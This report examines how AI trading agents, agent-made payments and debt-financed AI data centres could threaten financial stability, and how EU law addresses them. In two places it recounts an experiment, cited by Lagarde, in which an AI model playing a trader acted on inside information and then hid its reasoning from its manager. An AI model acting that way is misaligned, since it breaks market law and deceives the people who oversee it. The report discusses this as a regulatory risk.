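Few firms yet give AI enough freedom to cause these problems on a large scale. Breeden's statement that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work came from a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body.

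In a survey this year, 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Lagarde gave the figure on 1 October in *Where AI risks meet* (2026), her opening speech at the ESRB's annual conference. The share that lets AI trade alone must be smaller, since the figure includes recommendations and partial autonomy. But the figure counts firms rather than the money they manage, so one very large manager could matter more than dozens of small ones.

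She expected the share to matter more in future, because agents were starting to get more discretion over trading strategies. She cited research on algorithms that collude, and an experiment in which an AI model played a trader, acted on inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) reports her warning that agents acting without human control could amplify shocks and distort prices. The ECB followed this on 18 November with Weistroffer's (2026) study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*.

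Algorithms that learn are already common in some markets, even if agents are not. Adrian said that models drive much of the trading in shares, currencies and the most traded government bonds, and that high-frequency traders use machine learning heavily. The American regulator has approved a type of order on the Nasdaq exchange that relies on reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Adrian expects generative AI to shorten the time between designing a strategy and using it. He worried most that fast automated trading would spread to markets with fewer buyers and weaker safeguards.

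### What EU law requires of trading algorithms

The AI Act does not list trading as high-risk, so the relevant controls are in financial law. The main law is MiFID II (Directive 2014/65/EU), which has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. The definition covers AI agents as well as simple programs.

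An investment firm that trades this way must test its algorithms, limit the orders they can send and watch them in real time. Its alerts must go off within five seconds of a problem. The firm also needs a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. Exchanges and other trading venues must be able to halt trading in a share or other instrument when its price moves sharply in a short time. In exceptional cases they can also cancel trades.

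These controls suit a faulty algorithm at one firm. They are much less useful if 50 funds each sell €20 million of the same bonds. Together the funds would sell €1 billion, but no alarm would go off because none of them would have exceeded its limits. A kill function would cancel pending orders but could not reverse completed sales. Each fund would also have a reason not to use it, because a fund that stopped selling would be left holding bonds that the others were selling.

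MiFID II's rules on algorithms also generally don't cover fund managers that send their orders through a broker. The broker's limits apply to those orders, but nobody has to test the agent that chose them. Lagarde's survey was of asset managers like these. Trading halts have a similar gap, because dealers and investors trade many bonds directly with each other, without a venue that could halt trading. Adrian warned that circuit breakers may work less well in such markets.

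MiFID II does allow for some coordination. A venue that is important for a share must notify its national regulator when it halts trading in that share, so that authorities can decide whether to halt trading in it elsewhere in the EU. Investment firms must also identify the algorithm responsible for each decision to trade in their reports to regulators, so European authorities have part of the data that Goldstein lacks. But each firm uses its own codes for its algorithms, so the reports don't show whether two firms' algorithms rely on the same model. Adding that information would be a modest change.

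### Whether unintended coordination is market abuse

The Market Abuse Regulation, Regulation (EU) No 596/2014, bans insider dealing and market manipulation. Goldstein warned that regulators have traditionally needed evidence of communication or intent to act against collusion, and that algorithms may leave none. The EU's rules on manipulation are less vulnerable to this than he suggests, because a regulator can impose a fine without proving intent. The rules ban trades and other behaviour that give misleading signals about an asset or keep its price at an artificial level. The EU requires countries to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

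The bubbles in the second study could fit this definition. A regulator would still have to show that the price was artificial. The researchers could do that easily because they had set the asset's true value, but nobody knows the true value in a real market. Each firm could reply that its algorithm had bought after good news and sold when the price looked high, as investors often do. It is also unclear how to divide responsibility among several firms if no single one bought enough to create the bubble.

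The first study's algorithms would be harder to punish because they only bought less than they could have, which is difficult to call a misleading signal. EU competition law bans agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, but it lets a firm observe its rivals and adapt to them independently. An algorithm that has learned from prices alone that aggressive trading leads to losses seems lawful under these rules.

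Agents could also trade on inside information. If an agent finds a confidential takeover plan in a bank's files and buys the target's shares, the bank can hardly escape responsibility by saying that no employee knew. But the bank has to detect the trade first, and the agent's explanation is poor evidence if it can hide its reasons, as in the experiment that Lagarde cited. Cecchetti and colleagues, who proposed amending the rules on insider trading and market abuse, noted that enforcement often depends on finding a legally responsible person. The simplest amendment would state that a firm is responsible for whatever its agents do, but this would not settle whether holding back is an offence.

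### Breeden's three ideas

Breeden offered three ideas to explore rather than settled policy. The first was a guardrail, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The second was to include public policy aims in the agents' objectives. The third, which the Bank of England is already working on, was to run simulations that show which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

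It does this with Germany's central bank and the BIS's Innovation Hub in Project Logos, which observes agents based on language models in a simulated financial market. The Bank has also run stress exercises over several rounds, in which real firms learn how others have reacted and then respond. Software agents can repeat such an exercise thousands of times. Researchers could, for example, give half of the agents a different model, or delay some of their news by a minute, and see whether fewer sell at the same time. But language models and trial-and-error algorithms can behave very differently, as the ECB working paper found, so results for one may be a poor guide to the other.

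A trading agent's objective could include a policy aim, for example by having the agent maximise its profit minus a penalty for making a price fall worse. But a fund whose agent waits while others sell will lose money for its clients, so the rule would have to bind everyone. The penalty would also have to be small enough to let prices adjust to bad news. The algorithms in Goldstein's first study did harm by trading too cautiously, and a heavy mandatory penalty on aggressive selling could make prices similarly slow to adjust.

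### The trouble with a market-wide halt

The first difficulty with a halt is deciding when to use it. American stock markets pause automatically when the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day. This rule needs no judgement, but it stops trading whether the fall comes from faulty AI or from a sensible reaction to terrible news. A halt aimed at faulty AI would need someone to establish within minutes that agents were causing the fall and that they were wrong. It is not obvious who would do this in the EU, where venues and national regulators can stop trading but the ECB and the ESRB can't.

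Authorities could instead switch off only the agents that run on a suspect model. They would need to know which firms use that model, and switching off the agents would remove buyers as well as sellers. If those agents normally did half of the buying, prices might fall further without them.

A halt also prevents people from selling when they need cash. A fund has to repay investors who want their money back even if it can't sell the shares it holds, and a firm that trades with borrowed money may still have to supply collateral. Both may sell whatever they can in markets that remain open. A 15-minute pause does little harm of this kind and gives people time to find out what has happened, but a closure of several days could spread the trouble to other markets.

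Investors who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading when its main share index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule and acknowledged that it had drawn prices towards the threshold. AI could make this worse, since an agent that plans ahead might learn to sell when the index has fallen by 4%. Thresholds would be harder to exploit if authorities kept them secret or varied them, but investors would trust such thresholds less.

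Cross-border trading adds to the problem. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked much of it, but its algorithm still sold $1.4 billion on exchanges in several European countries before the trader cancelled the rest. That was a human error at a single bank. If AI agents at many firms were selling, a halt in the EU alone would send the orders to London or New York, where many of the same companies' shares also trade. The main financial centres would have to agree in advance on what triggers a halt, how long it lasts and in what order markets reopen.

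Danielsson and Uthemann propose a different automatic response, in which central bank support starts by itself in a crisis. This would give firms cash so they don't have to sell, and it wouldn't trap anyone. But firms may take more risk if they know help will come automatically. Now, when few firms let AI trade alone, simulations and better data on shared models would cost little and show whether the more drastic tools are needed.

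### When an agent pays

Agents that shop could affect far more people than agents that trade. In June Breeden said consumers had mostly used AI for recommendations and still made the payment themselves, but companies were working to automate payment too. Her examples were requests to book a holiday, refill a fridge or refresh a wardrobe.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, uses the word "agent" for a person or company that acts on behalf of a payment firm. It counts a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented, though the payer can consent to a series of payments at once. For most online payments, the customer must also confirm their identity in a way that ties the approval to one amount and one payee. This doesn't suit a request for an AI agent to refill the fridge, because neither the shops nor the amounts are known when the customer makes it. PSD2's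 technical standards make exceptions for small payments and for payees that the customer has listed as trusted. An AI agent could work within those exceptions, but it could not freely search for the best price.

Liability depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a criminal takes over the agent and pays himself, the customer didn't consent, and the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. But the bank may refuse if it can show gross negligence by the customer, and it might argue that giving passwords to an agent was gross negligence. If the agent itself buys the wrong thing, the bank can say that the customer had authorised it to shop.

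One existing rule comes close to fitting payments made by AI agents. Payers can ask for a refund within eight weeks if they approved a card payment or direct debit without knowing the exact amount, and the amount was higher than they could reasonably expect. That might cover an agent that pays €400 for a week's groceries, but not one that buys €80 of food the customer is allergic to.

Consumer law would reliably help with only one of Breeden's three examples, the wardrobe. People in the EU can usually return goods bought online within 14 days, so they could send back unwanted clothes, but the right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

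The customer might also want compensation from the company that made the agent. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not money lost on a bad purchase. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law on AI liability in 2025, so the customer would have to rely on national law and the agent's terms of service.

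The EU is replacing PSD2. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a new Payment Services Regulation, which strengthens protection against fraud, for example when a criminal pretends to be the customer's bank. An AI agent's mistake is a different problem because no fraud is involved, and Britain has not solved it either. According to Breeden, the Treasury plans to consult on how its payment rules should adapt to AI agents, and the Bank of England is helping to design a new retail payment system that can handle them.

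She also warned that AI companies and payment firms were developing separate technical rules for how agents deal with shops. If these rules are incompatible, a customer's agent may be able to buy only from shops that have joined the same system. Common standards could prevent this and could also record what the customer asked for, what limits they set and what the agent bought. A bank handling a complaint could then at least compare the purchase with the customer's original instruction.

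## How borrowing for AI could cause losses

Few firms let AI trade on its own yet, but borrowing to build AI is already large. Until 2025 the biggest technology firms could pay for their data centres out of earnings. Then their planned spending exceeded their earnings, and they began borrowing from almost every kind of lender, including European insurers, pension funds and savers. If AI earns less than the technology firms expect, some of those lenders will lose money.

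### From cash flow to bonds

The biggest spenders are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, five American companies known as hyperscalers because they run data centres on an enormous scale. They are on course to invest more than $1 trillion in AI over 2025 and 2026, according to BIS figures reported by Fortune (2026). In December 2025 analysts expected them to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by the following summer that forecast had risen to over $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 7 July.

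The hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money they have left after paying for running costs and investments, is shrinking, and analysts expect it to shrink further. The firms can make up some of the difference by selling new shares. Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion this way in the spring of 2026. Selling shares is safer than borrowing because shareholders can't demand their money back. But Morgan Stanley expects debt to provide more than half of the outside money that data centres need from 2026 to 2028.

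Much of that debt is in bonds. Nine large technology firms raised $122 billion by selling bonds in 2025, according to OECD figures in DevelopmentAid's *OECD*. Barclays expects the hyperscalers to raise $240 billion in 2026 from investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. The six biggest US banks usually sell $150–170 billion of comparable debt in a year. Investors have been eager to buy. Meta received $125 billion of orders for the $30 billion of bonds it sold in October 2025, according to IESE Insight. In February 2026 Alphabet sold a 100-year bond.

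AI companies owed only a small part of the debt in these markets at the start of 2026, but they account for much more of the new borrowing. The Bank of England gives these shares:

| Market | Share of existing debt at the end of 2025 | Share of new borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| US investment-grade bonds (five hyperscalers only) | 3% | Over 15% from January to early May 2026 |
| US high-yield bonds, which are riskier | 1% of a leading index | 41% in the first half of 2026, leaving out bonds that replaced older debt |
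| Private credit | Low | 34% in 2025, up from 9% in 2024 (OECD estimate) |

Other ways of counting give higher figures. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a paper for the Sintra forum, Slok (2026) attributed $140 billion of the $286 billion of investment-grade bonds issued in the year to June, or almost half, to AI. His figure is net of repayments and appears to cover more companies than the five hyperscalers, which probably explains most of the difference. Torsten Slok is chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm and large private lender.

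### Separate companies that own the data centres

A technology firm can rent a data centre from a separate company that borrows the money to build it, and the rent repays the loan. The technology firm has promised to pay rent for years, but the loan doesn't appear among its own debts. The lenders may be private credit funds, insurers or banks. They can bundle the rents from several data centres into bonds and sell those to other investors.

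Meta made an arrangement of this kind in October 2025 for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the company that is building it, and Meta owns 20%. Meta's first lease runs for only four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves early in the centre's life and the site has lost too much value, Meta has to make up some of the loss. Meta therefore keeps part of the risk, although this does not appear among its debts.

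*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026) examined the amounts involved in AI borrowing for the ECB's November review. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that big technology firms keep off their balance sheets, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Commitments of this kind usually include leases that have yet to begin and orders for undelivered equipment, so the $4 trillion is not all loans. A firm may be able to cancel some of these commitments for a fee.

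Before 2008, banks moved subprime mortgages into separate companies and sold bonds backed by them, and when borrowers stopped paying, nobody knew who would bear the losses. The Bank of England has a similar concern about AI debt, because complicated structures make it harder to see where the risk ends up. But subprime borrowers were households with poor credit records, while most of the hyperscalers have little debt for their size and credit ratings of AA- or better.

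The comparison fits weaker borrowers better. Some data-centre developers have no other business, and their lenders depend on a few leases for repayment. The risk of the debt depends largely on the quality of those leases and of any guarantees behind them.

### Companies that finance their own customers

Some AI companies also get money from their suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker invests €10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to buy €15 billion of chips. The chipmaker can now expect higher sales, so its shares rise, but it has paid for most of those sales itself.

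IMF staff examined 14 such deals made since 2023. The recipients promised $1.4 trillion in future revenue in return for about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). On average, they received about 68 cents of financing for each dollar of revenue they promised.

If a recipient gets into trouble, its backers expect less revenue, their investment in it loses value, and the debt behind the deal becomes riskier. Jason Wu of the IMF called this danger a "triple whammy", according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. Telephone equipment makers such as Lucent had a similar problem after the dotcom boom. They had lent customers money to buy their equipment, and lost both the loans and the sales when those customers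 failed.

Such deals can be sound. A supplier may know better than a bank which developers have good prospects, and if the developer finds enough paying customers, everyone gets their money back. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the demand would exist without the financing.

### Why leverage worries Adrian more than share prices

In late June, Adrian didn't think AI shares looked like a classic bubble. Early in 2026, US shares had been more expensive, relative to measures such as profits, than about 95% of the time in the past. By the Sintra forum, that figure had fallen to nearer 80%, partly because profits had been even better than investors expected. He would also expect almost everything in the sector to rise in a bubble, but investors were paying more for some chipmakers while selling shares in software firms that AI might put out of business.

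He was more worried about leverage among both borrowers and investors, ChannelNews reported. People who borrowed to buy shares may have to sell after a fall, while those who used savings can wait.

Some funds have to sell shares when prices fall, even if no lender asks them to. Suppose an exchange-traded fund promises twice the daily return on AI shares. It has €100 million from investors and borrows another €100 million, so it holds €200 million of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, its holding is worth €180 million. It still owes €100 million, which leaves €80 million for its investors. To keep its holding at twice that amount, it must sell €20 million of shares that day, reducing the holding to €160 million.

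Funds like this held only about $200 billion in the United States in mid-2026, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded funds that buy shares, according to the Bank of England. Hedge funds are probably the bigger concern. Their borrowing to invest in shares had reached a record, about 40% higher than a year earlier, and they had put more of the money into a few industries such as chipmaking.

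Adrian gave two reasons to doubt that the borrowing companies' profits will last. Developers may struggle to charge much for their models while customers can use open-source ones, and competition between the leading developers could push prices down. By his figures, credit markets fund about half of the hyperscalers' AI investment, so lower profits would now hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

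### A ten-year loan for five-year chips

Adrian also saw a "potential mismatch" between AI equipment and the debt that pays for it. Chips and data centres may go out of date quickly, while the loans can run for much longer.

Suppose a company borrows €100 million to buy chips. The chips lose their value evenly over five years, and the company repays the loan evenly over ten.

| Years after purchase | Value of the chips (€ million) | Debt still owed (€ million) | Gap (€ million) |
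|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company fails after three years, the lender is owed €70 million but can sell the chips for €40 million, so it loses €30 million. After five years the chips are worth nothing, so the lender would lose the full €50 million still owed.

The gap becomes a loss only if the company can't pay. Suppose it rents out the chips for €30 million a year after running costs and pays 6% interest. In five years it earns €150 million and pays the lender €74 million, including €24 million of interest. It has €76 million left, more than enough to repay the last €50 million. But if a better chip comes out after two years and halves the rent, the company earns only €105 million over the five years. That leaves it with €31 million, so it can't repay the €50 million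 without other income.

The company will also need new chips after five years if it wants to stay in business. If it borrows another €100 million, it will owe €150 million against chips worth €100 million. A lender might agree to this while AI is booming and refuse when it is not.

Most of the long-term debt so far has paid for buildings and power connections, according to the Bank of England. This reduces the risk, because they last longer than chips. If only €60 million of the original loan went on chips, and the other €40 million on a building that lasts 20 years, the building would still be worth €30 million after five years. The gap would then be €20 million instead of €50 million. However, a data centre that can't support the latest chips may lose its value much sooner than an ordinary building.

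Chips may also last longer than five years. They are in short supply and customers still want older ones, although fast innovation could shorten their useful lives. If the chips in the original example lasted eight years, they would be worth €37.5 million after five, and the gap would be only €12.5 million.

A long lease can protect the lender even if the chips become worthless. In the example, the company must pay the lender €16 million in the first year and a little less each year after that. If Microsoft signed a ten-year lease at €16 million a year and paid the running costs itself, the rent would cover every payment. Microsoft would then bear the loss from outdated chips, and it could afford to. If the lease lasted only five years, €50 million would still be outstanding when it ended, and the lender would have to hope for a renewal.

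The mismatch matters least for ordinary bonds from the strongest firms. Alphabet's 100-year bond will outlast any chip, but Alphabet can repay it from advertising or its other businesses. The mismatch matters most for a company that owns a single data centre and has one tenant on a short lease.

The risk is likely to grow because builders will need to borrow more for the chips themselves. JP Morgan estimates that AI chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years. The simplest solution would be loans that last only as long as the chips, but most bond investors prefer to lend for longer. Life insurers and pension funds, for instance, want to receive money decades from now, when they will have to pay their customers and members.

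### How a fall in AI shares could reach Europe

European savers may have more money in AI companies than they realise. The S&P 500 index of large US companies makes up about half of the world's listed shares by value, and AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500. A saver with €20,000 in a fund that follows the world's share markets therefore has roughly €5,000 in AI companies. If those shares halved in value, the saver would lose about €2,500, even if no other shares fell.

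Losses like that would make some households spend less but wouldn't in themselves stop banks from lending. The more dangerous effects come through debt. In an October 2025 interview, Adrian said a fall in prices was probably not a threat to financial stability on its own, but it could force some non-banks to sell and "then spill over into the banks as well" (Nicolaci da Costa, *IMF’s Adrian Sees Risks From Frothy Stocks*).

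If AI profits disappoint and AI companies' shares fall sharply, hedge funds with loans to repay may sell European government bonds to raise cash. Investors in other funds would ask for their money back, and those funds would sell too. The shares and bonds held by insurers and pension funds would lose value at the same time, even if every borrower were still paying interest.

Lenders then want more interest from all risky borrowers. Slok said companies in Europe had been able to borrow cheaply partly because investors everywhere were looking for higher returns, and warned that this could reverse even for companies with little connection to AI. If a Dutch packaging company had to refinance €200 million at a rate 3.5 percentage points higher, it would pay €7 million more a year and might cancel a new factory because of a problem at data centres in Texas.

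Some companies might not get a loan at all. Many private credit funds have promised to lend to certain companies on demand. When money is tight, these companies borrow what they were promised, and the funds may have to turn others away. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that this could cut off credit to the companies that need it most. Banks are also exposed, since they lend to such funds. In the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets fell below their minimum capital levels, up from 18% a year earlier. The test modelled a severe general downturn, so it doesn't measure what an AI crash alone would do.

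The Bank of England modelled how an AI crash would affect the British economy. It assumed that US shares fell by 45% over six quarters and that companies' borrowing costs rose by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe government debt. In this scenario, UK output was 2.2 percentage points lower. Higher borrowing costs caused about half of the damage, and lower share prices just over a third. This supports Adrian's view that debt deserves more attention than share prices.

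British banks would have survived, because they had already passed tests with worse economic assumptions. But in the model, the American and British government bond markets kept working normally, and the Bank warned that the consequences could have been more serious if they hadn't.

Government debt could also make an AI crash worse. Investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, which would make public debts easier to repay. If they lose faith in AI, they may also start to doubt that some governments can repay their debts. The trouble could also start with government debt, because higher interest rates on government bonds make future profits worth less today, and AI companies expect much of their profit to come years from now.

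### What euro area investors have at stake

The ECB expects direct losses at banks to be small. Its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) found that banks don't have material exposure to a fall in AI assets, but have strong links to non-banks that do. There are partial figures for the non-banks' exposure, but no reliable total.

US technology giants had about €40 billion of bonds outstanding in the euro area in late summer, a small part of the market, but they accounted for nearly 10% of new issues. These figures come from 金融界's *欧洲央行警告！美巨头万亿AI融资，或加剧欧元区信贷风险* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of a post on the ECB's blog, so they are best taken as approximate.

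Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of what Europeans could lose, because it would count bonds by where companies sold them, and some buyers were probably outside the euro area. It would also leave out the dollar bonds and American shares that European investors own, which are likely to be worth far more than €40 billion.

In its May review, the ECB found that pension funds and insurers had the most private credit as a share of their total assets, but that the amounts were relatively small, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. This measure covers private loans to all kinds of companies, not only AI companies. The ECB also warned in the review that the relevant exposures were rising rapidly and that private credit could amplify stress if AI earned less than expected, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*.

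Adding these figures together wouldn't give a useful total. A pension fund might own Microsoft shares, a Microsoft bond and part of a private loan to a data centre that Microsoft rents. These holdings would appear in three different sets of statistics, but all three could lose value on the same day. The Bank of England suspects that many financial firms don't know their own full exposure, because some of the deals are opaque.

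### The BIS's comparison with past booms

The BIS questioned whether the AI boom would last in its annual report of 28 June, which opens with *Progress and peril* (2026). In a passage that Fortune quoted, it thought the boom's scale and speed resembled those of earlier booms that "ended with an eventual reversal in investment, inducing economy-wide recessions". Reuters reported that experts were comparing the AI boom to episodes including the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom.

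The BIS also warned that a sudden reassessment of risk, whether because of higher interest rates or an AI bust, could be "similarly disruptive" to credit markets as the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web (2026). This warning is about the possible severity of the disruption, not its likelihood.

A recession can happen without a financial crisis. When the dotcom boom ended, share prices collapsed and the United States had a mild recession, but its banks came through fairly well. In 2008 the losses were on debt, and many of the investors and banks that held it had borrowed heavily. How closely an AI bust resembled either episode would depend on how much debt there was by then and who held it.

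The BIS became more concerned during 2026. In January its economists judged the risks to financial stability "moderate" in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), although they expected firms to rely more on debt. By June the BIS was describing AI financing as increasingly leveraged. In October Eren found in *Building AI on credit* (2026) that a growing share of the money came from long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

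### Why a fall in prices need not become a crisis

The hyperscalers still pay for much of the boom themselves. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside funding, mostly debt. The rest would come mainly from the hyperscalers' own earnings. If they lost confidence in AI, they could cut their investment and use those earnings to repay their debts. That would help their lenders but badly hurt companies that make chips or build data centres.

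Vamvakidis and Wu describe the earnings growth of the companies driving the boom as exceptional. But a chipmaker can profit from selling chips even if its customers don't make money from using them. The ECB also notes that circular financing makes true demand hard to judge.

Even if AI succeeds, its early investors could still lose money. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said in Sintra that the internet "proved to be better than anybody imagined", and "we still got the dotcom bubble", according to Reuters.

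Slok makes the best case for optimism about the debt. Much of the money comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, whose customers can't all withdraw their savings overnight, as a bank's can. A pension fund that has to pay pensions in 20 years is a natural lender to a data centre that will last that long. Many private loans are also backed by a hyperscaler's guarantee and by land and equipment that lenders could sell. He therefore expects any correction to be slower and more orderly than in earlier technology busts.

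Slok is right that patient lenders make a panic less likely, but they can still lose money. If a data centre's tenant leaves and nobody else wants the building, the pension fund loses its money however long it can wait. The 20-year period he cites also suits buildings much better than chips. And these investors are not always patient. Vamvakidis and Wu found that pension funds and insurers were using more derivatives, which can require them to find cash at short notice, and relying more on the same asset managers, who might all sell at once. Slok's employer earns money from the kind of lending he defends, which is a reason to check his argument, though not to dismiss it.

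The official bodies mostly agree with him that a fall in share prices need not cause a crisis. The Bank of England thinks a shock to shares alone would be unlikely to threaten the UK's financial stability directly. In October, the IMF thought an AI correction would not necessarily threaten stability unless other weaknesses amplified it, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026). Those weaknesses include heavy borrowing, which the IMF wants regulators to limit.

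### Prices and borrowing after the July warnings

By mid-November, no crash had followed the summer's warnings. AI shares had slipped a little in the weeks before the Sintra forum. In October the IMF still found markets resilient, and in November the ECB reported strong gains in share prices worldwide despite some recent volatility, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The ECB warned that these prices depended on ambitious profit forecasts, which cheaper AI models or trouble with financing could upset.

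Borrowing kept growing, and by the end of August Amazon and Alphabet were the year's biggest corporate borrowers in the euro area's bond market, according to an Arise News report on the same ECB blog post. The post warned that American technology firms could make borrowing more expensive for other companies and for governments.

There was little sign of this yet. On 6 November Lagarde (2026) answered a letter from two members of the European Parliament who had asked about the effect on governments. Citing the same blog post, she said there had so far been only small and temporary effects on similar companies, and no significant effect on government bonds. European investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly. But the hyperscalers were paying more to borrow, in both dollars and euros, because they were selling so many bonds. She expected AI borrowing to grow substantially and spread to more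 companies, and said its effect on the euro bond market was uncertain.

Interest rates on long-term government bonds had risen too, reaching their highest in two decades because of inflation and worries about public finances, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). AI companies that have to refinance their debts in the next few years may therefore pay higher rates even if investors remain as enthusiastic about AI as they were in July.

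## Which EU rules reach the lenders

No EU law limits how much a company can borrow to build data centres. The EU regulates lenders instead, and how much they can lend to one company depends on the type of lender. A bank can lend no more than a quarter of its core capital to one borrower. An insurer has no fixed limit, but needs extra capital once a single investment becomes large. EU law allows a loan fund to put all its money into one data-centre company.

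### Banks

A bank has to cover part of every loan with capital, which is money from shareholders and some long-term investors that can absorb losses. The Capital Requirements Regulation, (EU) No 575/2013, sets the minimum at 8% of the bank's assets, weighted for risk. Authorities add further buffers.

The weights require banks to hold more capital against risky data-centre loans. Under the standard method, in force since January 2025, a loan to a company with Microsoft's top credit rating has a weight of 20%, so a €100 million loan needs €1.6 million of capital. A loan to a company that exists only to build and run one data centre would often count as project finance. Its weight would be 130% during construction and normally 100% afterwards, so a €100 million loan would need €10.4 million of capital at first and normally €8 million later. Many large banks use their own models instead, but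 the regulation limits how far these can reduce the total.

The regulation also caps a bank's exposure to any one borrower, or group of connected borrowers, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the part that absorbs losses first. A bank with €40 billion of Tier 1 capital could lend up to €10 billion to one group. Borrowers are connected if they have the same owner, or if trouble at one would probably leave the other unable to repay. A developer and its only tenant might count as one group. But two developers with different tenants count separately, even though a fall in demand for AI could ruin both. The regulation does not cap a bank's total lending to AI companies.

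Banks also lend to the funds that finance data centres. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, each bank should set an overall limit on its exposure to lightly regulated lenders, including loan funds. A bank that knows too little about those lenders should keep this exposure within 25% of its capital.

### Insurers

Solvency II, Directive 2009/138/EC, lets insurers invest in almost anything whose risks they can measure and manage. They must hold enough capital to survive a year of losses expected only once in 200 years. Riskier investments add more to this requirement.

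The charge depends heavily on how someone has packaged the debt. These are the standard charges in 2026 on €100 million with a duration of five years (roughly the average time until the money comes back), before any reduction for diversification:

| Investment | Capital charge |
|---|---|
| Bond of a company rated AA | €5.5 million |
| Bond of a company rated BBB | €12.5 million |
| Private loan with no credit rating | €15 million |
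| AAA-rated part of an American securitisation | €62.5 million |

A securitisation turns a pool of loans or other payments into bonds, some of which bear losses before others. Lawmakers set such a high capital charge for insurers that hold these bonds partly because of the 2008 financial crisis. The EU has lower charges for securitisations that it recognises as simple and transparent, but the companies that set them up must be in the EU. An insurer investing in an American data centre therefore has a strong reason to prefer an unrated private loan to a top-rated securitised bond, although the bond is easier to sell and value. The Commission has adopted lower securitisation charges that will apply from 30 January 2027.

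An insurer must hold extra capital if it has too much invested in one company. The threshold is 1.5% of the relevant assets for borrowers rated BBB or worse, and usually for those with no rating. An insurer with €20 billion of these assets could therefore lend €300 million to an unrated data-centre company without holding this extra capital. If it lent €400 million, it would need a further €73 million of capital for the last €100 million. This makes the larger loan expensive, but the insurer may still make it.

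### Loan funds

The EU's newest rules for lenders are in Directive (EU) 2024/927, which revised the law on managers of alternative funds, a category that includes hedge funds and private credit funds. Member states had to apply it from 16 April 2026. It caps the leverage of funds that mainly make loans:

- **Funds that let investors withdraw money:** their investments can be worth at most 175% of the investors' capital.
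- **Closed-ended funds, whose investors have to wait:** the limit is 300%.

A closed-ended fund with €400 million from investors can therefore hold €1.2 billion of loans by borrowing the other €800 million. A loan fund must normally be closed-ended unless its manager can show the national supervisor that the fund could repay investors who leave. A fund that sells a loan it made must usually keep 5% of the loan, so that it has a reason to choose borrowers carefully.

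The directive also caps a fund's loans to any one bank, insurer, fund or other financial firm at 20% of the lending fund's capital. This cap doesn't cover loans to data-centre companies, though national law or the fund's own rules may require more diversification.

The leverage caps leave out a good deal of lending. They don't apply to a fund that mainly buys loans others have made. Funds that existed before 15 April 2024 are exempt if they have raised no new money since, and the rest generally have until April 2029 to comply. The caps also don't apply to a fund run from New York, even if European insurers have invested in it.

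Early in 2026, investors in US private credit funds with large loans to software and AI companies asked for so much money back that the funds often reached their withdrawal limits, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026). Most private credit funds in the euro area are closed-ended, so they are less vulnerable to withdrawals. But the ECB noted rapid growth in European long-term investment funds that are aimed at ordinary savers and allow some withdrawals.

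### Buyers of securitised debt

Banks, insurers and funds must also follow the EU Securitisation Regulation (2017/2402) when they buy securitised debt. Before they buy, they must check that the seller, or another firm behind the deal, is keeping at least 5% of the risk. They must also examine the underlying assets and get enough information to track how those assets perform.

The risk-retention rule for securitisations is the closest EU law comes to controlling how an American company borrows. If the company wants to sell a securitisation to European institutions, the deal's originator, sponsor or original lender must keep 5% of the risk, wherever the data centres are.

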